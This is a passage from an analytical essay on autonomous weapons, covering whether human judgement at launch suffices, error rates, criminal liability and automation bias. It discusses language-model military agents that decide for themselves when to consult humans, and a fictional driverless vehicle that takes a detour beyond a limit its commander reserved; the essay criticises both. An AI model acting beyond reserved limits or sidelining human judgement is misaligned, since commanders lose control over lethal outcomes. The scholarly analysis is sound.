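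### Weapons that halt in complex situations

A weapon can refer a decision back to a human only if it can detect that human input is needed. Some defenders propose programming it to freeze in complex situations that it cannot resolve. Lieblich replies that determining whether a situation is complex is itself a substantive decision that requires discretion. The weapon would therefore need discretion, which it lacks, to detect when it should freeze.

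He is right about complexity in general, but engineers can use a cruder rule. A weapon that holds fire whenever it detects a person within 100 metres only has to detect people and measure distance. Suppose it meets 100 vehicles, of which 20 raise a real legal question, and the rule stops it from attacking in 17 of those cases and in 30 of the straightforward ones. The army loses 30 lawful attacks, and the rule fails to stop the weapon in three difficult cases. A stricter rule would miss fewer difficult cases but prevent more lawful attacks.

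The remaining cases are likely to be the ones nobody thought of, such as a crew trying to surrender from inside a closed vehicle. A crude halting rule therefore makes the weapon more cautious, which may save many lives, but people have still fixed its response in advance.

Lieblich's reply is much stronger against more capable software that might look for anything that seems wrong, instead of checking for one sign of trouble. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, examines military agents built on large language models, which turn a plain-language instruction into a plan, carry it out with other tools and revise it as they go. A conventional system requests human input at thresholds that people have set, whereas an agent can determine when to request it. In one of her examples, an agent has a record that the shade of trees altered the colour of a similar vehicle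 last time, so it proceeds with less confidence than usual or sends another sensor, without consulting anyone. Even if programmers write explicit rules about when to call a human, the language model has to interpret them.

Holland Michel raises a different worry in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*. He argues that a machine that declines a command may prevent people from breaking the law, but doesn't enable them to comply with it, because their own capacity to follow the law deliberately plays no part. A commander whose weapon refuses to fire beside a school has not judged that strike any more than one whose weapon fires. The worry is weaker if the commander chose the rule that halts the weapon, since the refusal then carries out the commander's intention. The children's survival also matters far more than whether the commander exercised judgement. But a refusal that the commander never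 thought of is poor evidence that a human made the judgement earlier.

### Whether machines still lack discretion

Lieblich and Benvenisti say only that machines will be incapable of discretion "at least in the foreseeable future", as the abstract of their chapter puts it, and Lieblich applies his conclusion to autonomous weapons only as long as they lack true discretion. In 2016 he could assume that these weapons would follow predetermined algorithms. That still accurately describes the radar-hunting Harpy, but not the most capable AI.

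As Davidovic explains, people had to program the goals of older battlefield systems before deployment. A commander could tell an agent during an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent could then reason across the available camera feeds and might detect in three of them a little blue that matched the hostage's clothes. It could also revise its own threat assessments. For instance, if new radar data resembled the pattern that preceded an ambush, it could raise its assessment of an area it had rated low-threat six hours before.

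She does not say that armies already use agents in exactly this way, but the American defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing them for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

An agent that doubts its evidence, looks for more and changes its plan is doing at least part of what Lieblich meant by metacognition. This puts his premise in doubt if he meant only the ability to reconsider one's approach to a case. But if he meant something more, such as understanding what it is to take a life, performance tests cannot show whether a machine has it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, assesses language models' targeting behaviour against legal norms and against thresholds for acceptable civilian harm based on American military practice. Such a benchmark can show whether a model's choices stay within those limits,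 but not whether the model gave the farmer the consideration that respect requires.

Better machines would also weaken the argument from the quality of decisions. Heller (2023) argues that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. Lieblich could not dismiss a good record over many years of varied fighting as he can a good result in a single case.

The argument would then depend on respect alone. Lieblich says that humans should decide because they are "the only agents of 'true' discretion", but this reason would no longer hold if machines acquired such discretion. He would need to explain why respect requires a human rather than any decision-maker capable of considering the case.

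However, flexible machines do not support the earlier-phase claim. Davidovic considers the reply that people exercise enough judgement when they develop and test an agent. She agrees that humans need not decide at every step, but thinks their judgement can become too remote from the outcome to serve its purposes, which include safety and responsibility. She says human judgement must at least be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. It may not be when an agent breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change.

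The simple tank-hunting weapon arguably passes. It struck this tank because a commander had ordered tanks in this valley destroyed and had accepted a certain risk to civilians. Suppose the commander had told an agent to keep the enemy's armour from reaching the river, and the agent chose this tank after revising its plan twice. Nobody would have fixed the response in advance, so Lieblich's objection that discretion is bound in advance would no longer apply. But it would be much harder to say that a human had made the decision at noon.

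## What a commander can foresee and answer for

A commander who orders a launch at noon has made a judgement about the strike at three o'clock only if they had some idea of what the weapon would do. Lieblich, in the Geneva talk that drew on his chapter with Benvenisti, argues that this creates a dilemma for defenders of autonomous weapons. He thinks the commander probably cannot predict how the weapon will operate, and an order to launch an unpredictable weapon is not a judgement about what follows. If the commander could foresee exactly how the weapon would behave, it would be too simple to meet the law's complex standards. If people could adjust it significantly up to the last minute, it might not be autonomous.

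### Foreseeing a range of outcomes

A commander may be unable to foresee each engagement by an autonomous weapon but still know the range of things the weapon might do and roughly how likely they are. Similarly, an artillery officer who fires twenty shells at a trench cannot say where any one will land, but knows how widely such shells scatter and can judge whether that is acceptable with a village 300 metres away. Lieblich's argument holds only for a commander who does not know the range of things the weapon might do, or who has no good basis for judging how likely they are.

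Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, similarly distinguishes between two archers. The expert senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, and so controls the shot even though a gust may still carry the arrow away. The novice wants to hit the same target but shoots without considering the conditions. Devitt adds that control depends on how long the arrow is in the air and what could happen in that time. Schmitt and Thurnher concede a similar point about the time since the last human input.

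A commander cannot foresee a weapon's effects from knowing its software alone. Lieblich notes that a weapon with rigid programming can still be unpredictable, because the results of even a simple rule depend on what is in the area where the weapon is used.

If the law governs how people use weapons, as Wood (2025) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, even a crude weapon that attacks every large warm object could be used lawfully in a stretch of desert that contains only tanks. The claim that a predictable weapon must be too simple to use lawfully assumes instead that the weapon itself has to meet the law's standards.

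Lieblich also conflates predicting how well a weapon will perform with predicting each thing it will do. Someone can trust a calculator to multiply two long numbers without knowing the answer beforehand. A commander could likewise have good grounds to expect a sophisticated weapon to hold fire near civilians without foreseeing where it would encounter them. Those grounds are hard to get, because no army can test a weapon in every situation it might face in a town, whereas engineers can check a calculator against known answers.

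His point about adjustable weapons is partly about terminology. If last-minute adjustment makes a weapon lawful, a defender need not care whether anyone calls it autonomous. But where the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can adjust the weapon, and the defender has to rely on the commander's knowledge of the range of outcomes.

### A constructed example with forty vehicles

Suppose, using invented numbers, the tank-hunting weapon meets 40 vehicles during the afternoon and classifies each one correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others. On average it makes 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 errors. The chance that it makes none is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 0.45, so the chance of at least one error is about 55 per cent. If dust lowers its accuracy to 0.96, the expected number of errors doubles to 1.6 and the chance of at least one rises to about 80 per cent.

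The weapon can misclassify a tank as a lorry and let it escape, or misclassify a lorry as a tank and destroy it. If half of the 40 vehicles are civilian, the weapon has about a one in three chance of striking at least one civilian vehicle, even at the higher accuracy.

A commander who knows these figures and launches has judged this rate of error acceptable in order to destroy the armour in this valley. That is a real judgement, which others could criticise or defend. But suppose the weapon destroys a milk lorry. The commander and the programmers knew that something like this might happen, but no person looked at this lorry and mistook it for a tank. A general who sends out forty tank crews also accepts in advance that some of them will make mistakes, but each of those mistakes is made by a gunner who might have looked again and whom an investigator could question.

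The commander also accepted the error rate only under the conditions assumed at noon. If dust rises at two o'clock, the weapon continues attacking with an 80 per cent chance of error, although the commander agreed to 55 per cent and nobody has judged the higher rate acceptable.

The calculation treats the errors as independent, like separate rolls of a die. Software errors often occur together, because whatever misled the software once is likely to mislead it again. Devitt's later chapter, *Meaningful human command*, mentions fog in which a system misreads every vehicle as a truck. Suppose that such fog fills the valley on one day in fifty and makes the weapon wrong about all 40 vehicles, while on every other day it is right about all of them. Its average accuracy is still 98 per cent, but the risk is very different:

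| Assumption | Expected errors | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 per cent accurate, independent errors | 0.8 | 55 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 96 per cent accurate, independent errors | 1.6 | 80 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Always right on 49 days in 50, always wrong on the other | 0.8 | 2 per cent | 2 per cent, with 40 errors |

Testing is also worse at finding errors that occur together. An army that tested the weapon on 40 vehicles a day for 30 days would have 1,200 results but only 30 samples of the weather. The chance of no fog on any of those days is about 55 per cent, so the testers would probably record no errors and report that the weapon was flawless. A commander who relied on that report would have much less evidence than 1,200 independent results would provide.

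Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, which keep arising in war. She adds that there is no agreement on what error rate would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and asks whether it would be 50 per cent or 70. So even a commander who knew the true rate would have no agreed legal limit to compare it with.

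### The state, the commander and the programmer

The state, the commander and the programmer might all have to answer for the destruction of the milk lorry, but under different rules. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, separate the responsibility of states from the criminal guilt of individuals. A state is responsible for any breach of the law by its soldiers or others whose conduct counts as its own, even if no individual has been found guilty. It is hard to decide whether destroying the lorry was a breach or an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented. Bo and colleagues expect the unpredictability of autonomous weapons to make this harder.

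To convict a person of a war crime, a court also has to establish that person's state of mind. Four possibilities matter here:

- *Intent:* the commander wants the weapon to hit civilians.
- *Knowledge:* the commander is practically certain that it will.
- *Recklessness:* the commander sees an unjustified risk that it will and launches anyway. Lawyers in many countries use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts it.
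- *Negligence:* the commander should have seen the risk but did not.

Intent or practical certainty is clearly enough for a conviction, but recklessness may not be. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that lawyers have read the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I to include recklessness, but that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, excludes it. Scholars disagree about *dolus eventualis*. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court kept to a strict reading in *Katanga* and refused to base guilt on the acceptance of a risk.

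Suppose the commander had read a forecast of dust, knew the dust would double the error rate and launched anyway with no need to hurry. A court that accepts recklessness could convict, but the International Criminal Court probably could not. If the commander never looked at the forecast, that would be negligence, which neither court's standard covers.

If the weapon meets 400 vehicles instead of 40, and half of them are civilian, the commander can be about 98 per cent sure that it will strike at least one civilian vehicle by mistake. That certainty cannot by itself amount to knowingly attacking civilians, or every general in a large war would be guilty, since some soldier is practically certain to misidentify someone. One answer is that the crime requires knowledge about a particular attack, and the commander is certain only about the total. But defenders who count the whole deployment as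 one attack cannot easily use that answer, because on their reading the commander is practically certain that *this* attack will strike a civilian vehicle, and has to justify that at launch.

Schmitt and Thurnher regard some launches as the war crime of indiscriminate attack, but Bo points out that neither treaty defines a separate crime of failing to distinguish. Courts, including the Yugoslavia tribunal in *Galić* and the International Criminal Court in *Ntaganda*, have instead prosecuted indiscriminate attacks as attacks directed at civilians. She thinks that crime fits indiscriminate attacks poorly, because someone who attacks indiscriminately has usually risked harming civilians without aiming at them.

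Another problem arises when an operator watches the weapon and fails to stop it, as might happen in Bo's example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. The treaties describe the crimes as actions, such as "launching" an attack. Most national laws also punish people who fail to act when they have a duty to. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from such failures, but the Rome Statute has no such clause. Under any of these laws, guilt generally depends on whether the person was able to act. After the noon launch, a commander with a jammed link cannot stop the weapon, so a prosecutor would have to base the whole case on the decision to launch.

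Programmers are further from the strike. Schmitt and Thurnher would hold them guilty only if they designed the weapon to commit war crimes. Bo regards it as an open question when programmers, or the officials who review a new weapon's legality, could be criminally responsible. Suppose a programmer knew about the fault in fog and left it out of the test report. The commander would then have made a careful judgement based on a false number. The programmer seems much more to blame for the lorry, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the programmer had the required state of mind about an attack that nobody had planned when the programmer wrote the report.

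### Whether a responsibility gap opens

Heller argues that autonomous weapons create no special problem of criminal responsibility. As Bo reports his case, a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. This gap in responsibility already exists, so autonomous weapons would matter only if they widened it, and Heller expects them to narrow it by misidentifying fewer targets. Hepworth and colleagues' 2026 chapter, also titled *Meaningful human command*, adds that people always make a series of decisions before they deploy a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Bo and colleagues note that weapons can keep digital logs, which may make that chain easier for investigators to follow.

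Bo agrees that a gap already exists but says nobody has to accept it. She describes how responsibility can disappear in ordinary targeting, where the analyst blames the commander's pressure, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone believes someone else caused the deaths. Adding software, data labellers and testers gives each of them more to blame. She writes that, as of May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

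Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, worry about acts by autonomous weapons that would be crimes if a person did them. Everyone from the manufacturer to the commander could point to their limited role or the weapon's unpredictable behaviour, and a court might be unable to find that any of them had the required state of mind. Relaxing the standard might not solve this. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication*, a summary of an earlier article by Bo, even *dolus eventualis* would often be insufficient, because working with autonomous systems changes what people can know.

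Heller is right about honest mistakes. A crew that took every reasonable care and still hit the lorry would not be guilty, and it is hard to see why someone must be guilty when a careful commander's weapon does the same. His comparison is less convincing for careless killing. If a gunner fires at the lorry without looking, courts that accept recklessness as grounds for guilt could convict the gunner. If the weapon fires at it because of a sensor fault, nobody at the scene was careless, and the court can only examine the conduct of the people who built the weapon and the commander who sent it.

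So people who make early decisions are responsible, but mainly for what they knew and checked at the time. The commander answers for accepting the weapon's error rate and for the evidence behind it, but not for the weapon mistaking a lorry for a tank. Investigators can use the chain that Hepworth and colleagues describe to identify whom to question, but being in that chain does not mean that someone committed a crime.

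The opposite danger is that a court wanting someone to answer for the lorry will blame the commander for a fault that only the programmer could have found. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents, which found that people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

### Agents that change the plan

The calculation about 40 vehicles works because the weapon's task is always the same, to determine whether something is a tank. Davidovic discusses agents built on language models, whose tasks can change during a mission. In one example, an officer tells an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent divides this into smaller goals, such as watching the sector, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions. It can reorder these goals when a new radar track appears or replace some of them if communications fail. It also decides when to ask a human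 for help.

This flexibility is useful to armies, but it also makes the agent's behaviour harder to foresee. Because an agent keeps updating its memory, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer. The officer then cannot easily tell whether the difference comes from information in the agent's memory or from a mistake. Memory also makes test results less reliable as evidence, since after a week in the field an agent may no longer behave as it did in testing.

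Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management system, runs on such agents. But in January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people command groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language, and she thinks language-model agents may be the only way to do that.

Davidovic's test is whether human judgement helps to explain the outcome, in the ordinary sense that we would mention it first if asked why an attack hit one target and not another. In her example, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near a murder and that the accused owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the main reason for the wrongful charge is the officer's omission. Davidovic argues that a human who approves a strike is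 in the prosecutor's position if an agent selected the evidence behind it.

The result of the test depends on which event we ask about. The commander's order explains why there was an attack in the valley, whether by an agent or by the simple tank-hunting weapon. It does not explain why the milk lorry burned, even with the simple weapon, because the main reason is a misclassification. So the simple weapon passes the test for the tanks it destroys but not for its errors. An agent may fail even for its successes, for example if it stops the enemy's armour by destroying a fuel lorry under a plan that no human made.

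Davidovic doubts that people could supervise such an agent as it works, because it processes too much information too quickly and the supervisor would have to be another AI system. She considers banning these agents from managing battles and from combining intelligence for lethal attacks, but thinks a ban is unrealistic. Instead she recommends more demanding tests, safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. She also warns against relying on nominal human involvement, which she calls "window dressing".

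### Advance directives and meaningful human command

Devitt wants to make the earlier decision specific enough for a commander to answer for it. In *Meaningful human command*, she proposes that the commander prepare an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system that people cannot supervise. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. The commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulations would slow down fast engagements and speed up long undersea patrols until a person could follow and judge them.

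The commander would then sign a document with nine kinds of content:

- the system's capabilities and weaknesses
- the terrain and weather in which it may operate
- the missions it may carry out and their limits
- the legal framework
- the commander's goals and tolerance for risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures
- plans for recovering damaged equipment
- records for later review

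For the tank-hunting weapon, the directive could state that the 98 per cent figure came from tests in clear weather, and could order the weapon to stop attacking when visibility falls below a certain distance. The commander would then have decided in advance what the weapon should do in fog. The directive would also distinguish functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised, so that investigators would not have to work this out after the lorry burned.

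Devitt argues that to be responsible, a commander must be free to decide, understand the situation and be capable of the task. She compares this with informed consent in medicine, where misleading or missing information can invalidate a patient's decision. By that standard, a commander who never learned of the fault in fog could not fully answer for its results, regardless of the signed document.

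Devitt acknowledges the weakness of her model. Doctors have used care directives since the 1970s, and she cites extensive evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients cannot discuss every combination of illness and treatment, and their condition changes quickly near the end of life. War is not much more predictable. Devitt hopes that directives might work better for machines, because people can restrict what a machine does. The comparison is also weak because a patient accepts risks to their own body, whereas a commander accepts them on behalf of a lorry driver who has no say.

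Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase "meaningful human command" for something much less detailed. They start from mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why but let them decide how. A commander would state a purpose, an end state and limits on risk, and the machine would choose its own actions within them. Hepworth and colleagues say it may be impossible to predict those actions, and they do not try to. They want designers and officers to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences similar to those that guide the commander.

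Their fictional example involves an unarmed task. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle has orders to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has not got through and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

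Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative commanders expect from good soldiers. It is a sensible choice for an ambulance, but the commander had reserved decisions about longer detours, and the vehicle made one itself as soon as the link failed. If the 5 per cent had been a limit on civilian deaths, the same behaviour would have removed the part of the order the commander could most clearly answer for. With a human driver, there would at least be another person responsible for exceeding the limit.

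A detailed directive lets the commander foresee and answer for more of what the weapon does, but it also fixes more of the weapon's responses in advance, which Lieblich calls bound discretion. A broad statement of purpose lets the weapon adapt, but human intent then explains less of what it does. An order could combine the two by leaving the route and timing open while fixing what the weapon may attack, where, and at how much risk to civilians. Engineers would put those limits in code that no language model interprets, as Davidovic advises. The weapon would also have to hold fire when it reached a limit and could not contact anyone, even if that meant letting a tank escape.

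## What a human adds at the moment of attack

Suppose the tank-hunting weapon stays within its limits, holds fire when it cannot contact anyone, and breaks the law less often than human crews do. A critic who still wants a person involved at three o'clock has to explain what that person would add.

### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that the weapons obey the law at least as well as people do. They admit it is unclear how a soldier who kills a lawful target differs from the people who programmed and launched a weapon that kills the same target. They answer that the soldier could have chosen not to kill.

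The argument starts from the undisputed point that the law of armed conflict permits armies to attack enemy soldiers and equipment but never requires them to. A soldier who has settled every legal question about a target therefore still has to decide whether to fire. When a weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile, nobody makes that decision.

One example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot Fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer retells this and similar stories in *Just and Unjust Wars* as cases of the "naked soldier".

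People usually tell such stories in praise of compassion, which invites the reply that a soldier who can feel pity can also feel hatred. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this reply by valuing the choice itself, whatever its motive, even a whim. Their first reason is dignity, which they think includes the belief that nobody has settled your life in advance. Soldiers need this belief when they fire, and so do the people they aim at, who can at least hope to be spared. Their second reason is the amount of killing. Human armies attack only some of the targets the law allows, but autonomous weapons might attack every lawful target they find.

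Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a great reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss of choice, but a state would have to make a strong case for this, ideally when its lawyers review the new weapon. They look for a legal basis for their objection in the principle of humanity and, with more confidence, in human rights law, though they doubt that states will accept either.

The argument's weak point is that the law leaves armies free to hold fire but doesn't specify who in an army must have that freedom, or when. A government can decide to spare a bridge, and a general can decide to bypass a garrison. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves mention others in the chain of command as well as the soldier. So a defender of the earlier-phase claim can say that the commander used this freedom at noon by attacking the tanks in one valley and leaving those in the next alone. A gunner under orders may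 have much less of it, since an army can punish him for letting a tank go on a whim even though the law of armed conflict allows it. But at noon the commander could not act on a reason to spare someone that appeared only at three o'clock.

### A crew washing in a stream

Suppose the weapon finds the tank beside a stream with its engine still warm. The three crewmen are washing a few metres away, and their rifles are inside the tank. They have not surrendered and are not wounded, so they are lawful targets, but for the next quarter of an hour they are no danger to anyone. The weapon detects the right shape and heat and no civilians, so it fires. A human gunner could do the same, but could also wait for the men to move off, or scare them away, and then destroy the empty tank.

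British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War had a similar choice when they saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. After some debate they frightened him off. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller sides with the sergeant, arguing that the German had been trained to kill and, for all the British knew, might later have murdered prisoners. Heller adds that such mercy is harmless to an army only while it is rare, and that an army defending its country could lose the war if too many of its soldiers refused to fire.

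Heller also argues that such mercy is too rare to matter, because nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. His source is a Vietnam War statistic about how many soldiers shot at the enemy. Soldiers who shot at some people may have spared others, so the figure is poor evidence of how often soldiers show mercy. His argument about distance is more convincing. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet or a rocket crew 50 miles away cannot see details such as a person's trousers, so replacing either crew with an autonomous weapon would remove very little mercy, though replacing a gunner who can see the stream might remove more.

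The sergeant's complaint is also weaker in the stream case than at Anzio. The commander wanted the tank destroyed, and a gunner who waits ten minutes can still destroy it. The three men may fight again in another tank, but that is a much smaller setback than abandoning the mission.

### Whether engineers could program restraint

Engineers could write a rule for the stream. If the weapon detects people on foot moving away from a tank, it waits up to ten minutes for them to get clear and then fires. A weapon with this rule might spare crews more reliably than human gunners, some of whom would shoot at once. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that programmed restraint would weaken their argument, but see little sign that states plan to build it. They are less sure that it would restore human agency, because people would have programmed the restraint in advance too.

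This doubt is hard to reconcile with their view that a whim would be enough. A weapon could draw a random number before each lawful strike and spare the target one time in twenty. Nobody could predict which targets it would spare, and everyone in its sights would have some reason to hope. Yet few people would think the random number had replaced what Orwell did, which was to notice something about the man and treat it as a reason not to shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky can reply that they value human agency and not just unpredictability, but they must then explain why a human whim is better than a random number. The natural explanation is that a human can recognise another human, which brings them back close to the argument from compassion.

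People can decide on some kinds of restraint in advance, such as a general policy of letting crews get clear of their tanks, and perhaps they decide better then than during an attack. But no programmer would have written a rule about sparing a soldier who is holding up his trousers as he runs. A more flexible machine might respond to such an unexpected sight. The objection would then depend on the decision-maker being human, as Lieblich's argument from respect does.

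### Heller's case for deciding in cooler moments

Heller's article mainly argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Human Rights Watch, for example, imagined a soldier who comes across children playing with toy guns near their frightened mother, and argued that a human would understand the situation. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. This soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger and shoot.

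He supports this with psychological research. In one experiment, Fleming and colleagues showed American military cadets a man's face, then briefly showed them a man holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a drill. The cadets had to decide as fast as possible whether to shoot. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

Heller concludes from this that targeting decisions are better made before the battle than during it. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, which is less prone to bias. Combat forces people to think fast, whether they are holding a rifle or supervising a weapon on a screen. The people who program and activate an autonomous weapon work before the battle, when they are better rested and have time to check things. Heller therefore wants armies to replace "meaningful human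 control" during the attack with what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People would choose a lawful target or class of targets beforehand, and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could.

Schmitt and Thurnher only needed to show that the law accepts an early judgement. Heller goes further and argues that early judgement is usually better.

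Heller is probably right that commanders think better when they decide in advance, but they also have less information then. A commander deliberating at noon cannot know that the crew will be washing at three. Calm does not remove every bias either. Planners can be overconfident about a plan they have had for weeks, and overconfidence is one of the biases Heller discusses. He concedes that people who activate a weapon may trust it too much or too little, but expects this to happen less when they are not in a hurry.

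In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic reply that critics can accept every human failing on Heller's list, because the critics' objection is to a machine taking over a role that used to depend on human judgement. Heller had argued that soldiers already kill without choosing a particular target, as in "reconnaissance by fire", when troops shoot at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers still understand, as they fire, that they may be killing someone. They argue that programming a weapon whose exact actions nobody can know is not the same as deciding in the moment to fire.

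This is a real difference in the attacker's thinking, but it matters to the person in the trench only if it sometimes stops the attacker from firing. Schwarz and Renic could say that it matters morally anyway, as Lieblich thinks respect does, but then they would disagree with Heller about ethics, not about how soldiers behave.

They also accuse Heller of idealising the machine. He cites two accuracy figures of about 95 per cent, both from companies' promotional material. One is for a scanner that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than humans "an article of faith". AI has improved so much that this is now too dismissive, but they are right about the evidence. A scanner's accuracy in a mall is very weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in a dusty valley where the enemy is trying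 to fool it. If Heller's comparison uses a soldier who has not slept for 36 hours, it should also use a weapon operating in poor conditions, such as with dirt on its lens.

### What routine does to the people who authorise force

Heller assumes that the people who decide early will keep thinking carefully. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), give reasons to doubt this. They grant that soldiers commit atrocities in anger, but point out that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. They worry that autonomous weapons will encourage killing of that kind.

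They borrow their account of how it happens from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken people's moral resistance to violence:

- *Authorisation:* someone with authority has approved the violence, so the people who carry it out no longer feel that they are choosing.
- *Routinisation:* the work becomes a series of small technical steps, with few points at which a moral question would come up.
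- *Dehumanisation:* the victims become a category, and the people who process them lose some of their own sense of responsibility.

In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead. This rewarded soldiers for killing and encouraged them to treat anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. The American drone programme supposedly began by targeting confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but Renic and Schwarz argue that its standards fell as the strikes became routine. President Obama later said he had to impose reforms and remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice".

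Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons themselves to become an authority that commanders and operators hesitate to question. They stress that they do not consider these weapons morally equivalent to the genocides they also discuss.

Human judgement can diminish after it moves to an earlier phase of targeting, which is a problem for the claim that it only moves. The first time a commander accepts a limit of one civilian death per tank, he may agonise over it. By the fortieth launch, the number is already on the form and he may sign with little thought, though the paperwork records the same decision each time.

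This argument draws on history, not on measurements of what happens to commanders who launch autonomous weapons. People did the killing in Vietnam and chose the targets of the drone strikes, so having a human involved at the moment of attack did not prevent the decline. Routine is as much a danger for an operator who approves strikes one by one as for a commander who approves them in advance. An army could slow the decline in both cases, for example by making limits expire after a few days so that someone has to justify them again.

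### Whether a late approval is a real decision

An army could respond to these problems by requiring an operator to approve every strike. According to Heller, most proposals for human control follow three conditions set out in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. The operator must be fully aware of the situation in the target area, have enough time to think about the target, and be able to stop the attack quickly. An operator who can only stop the attack meets just the last of these conditions.

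Even an operator who has the time may not use it, because of automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define this as relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. An operator who accepts 99 per cent of a system's recommendations is not biased if 99 per cent of them are right and the operator notices the others. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even though the evidence favours it. The crew of the *Vincennes* may have made that error when they ignored the ship's computers.

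Heller uses research on automation bias to argue against late control. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts are as prone to over-relying on machines as novices, that both teams and individuals do it, and that warning people does not prevent it. It typically happens when people have several tasks at once. People also check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. If one recommended target in every 1,000 is wrong and an operator handles 80 an hour, the operator will encounter a mistake about once every 12.5 hours, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

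The operator's view of the target may be a bigger problem than inattention. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), argues that AI systems are more than tools because they influence what their operators notice and can question. ATLAS, an American project for ground vehicles, was meant to let crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. It gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, but a crew in a hurry may never consider anything not on the list.

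Operators may also be unable to tell why an object is on the list. Schwarz describes a neural network that learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood on snow. Someone who saw only the label "wolf" could not have discovered this. Operators of a weapon might eventually learn its quirks, but each software update can change them. Schwarz doubts that a person in this position can make a morally meaningful decision.

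That conclusion is too sweeping, because an operator who also has a scout on the radio, or an ordinary camera picture of the stream, can contradict the system. Whether an approval is a real decision therefore depends partly on whether the operator has information that the system did not select.

### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested how far people defer to machines in military tasks by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented adults in cities. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be. They had registered their hypotheses in advance.

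The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Shany and Shereshevsky report that participants trusted a highly trained human more than a highly trained AI, but trusted a poorly trained AI more than a poorly trained human.

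It is unclear how well this carries over to war. Horowitz and Kahn reasonably say that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ much from the public at this task. But the participants were answering a survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn also chose not to propose new hypotheses about time pressure, which they considered well studied, although it is one of the main worries about approvals in combat.

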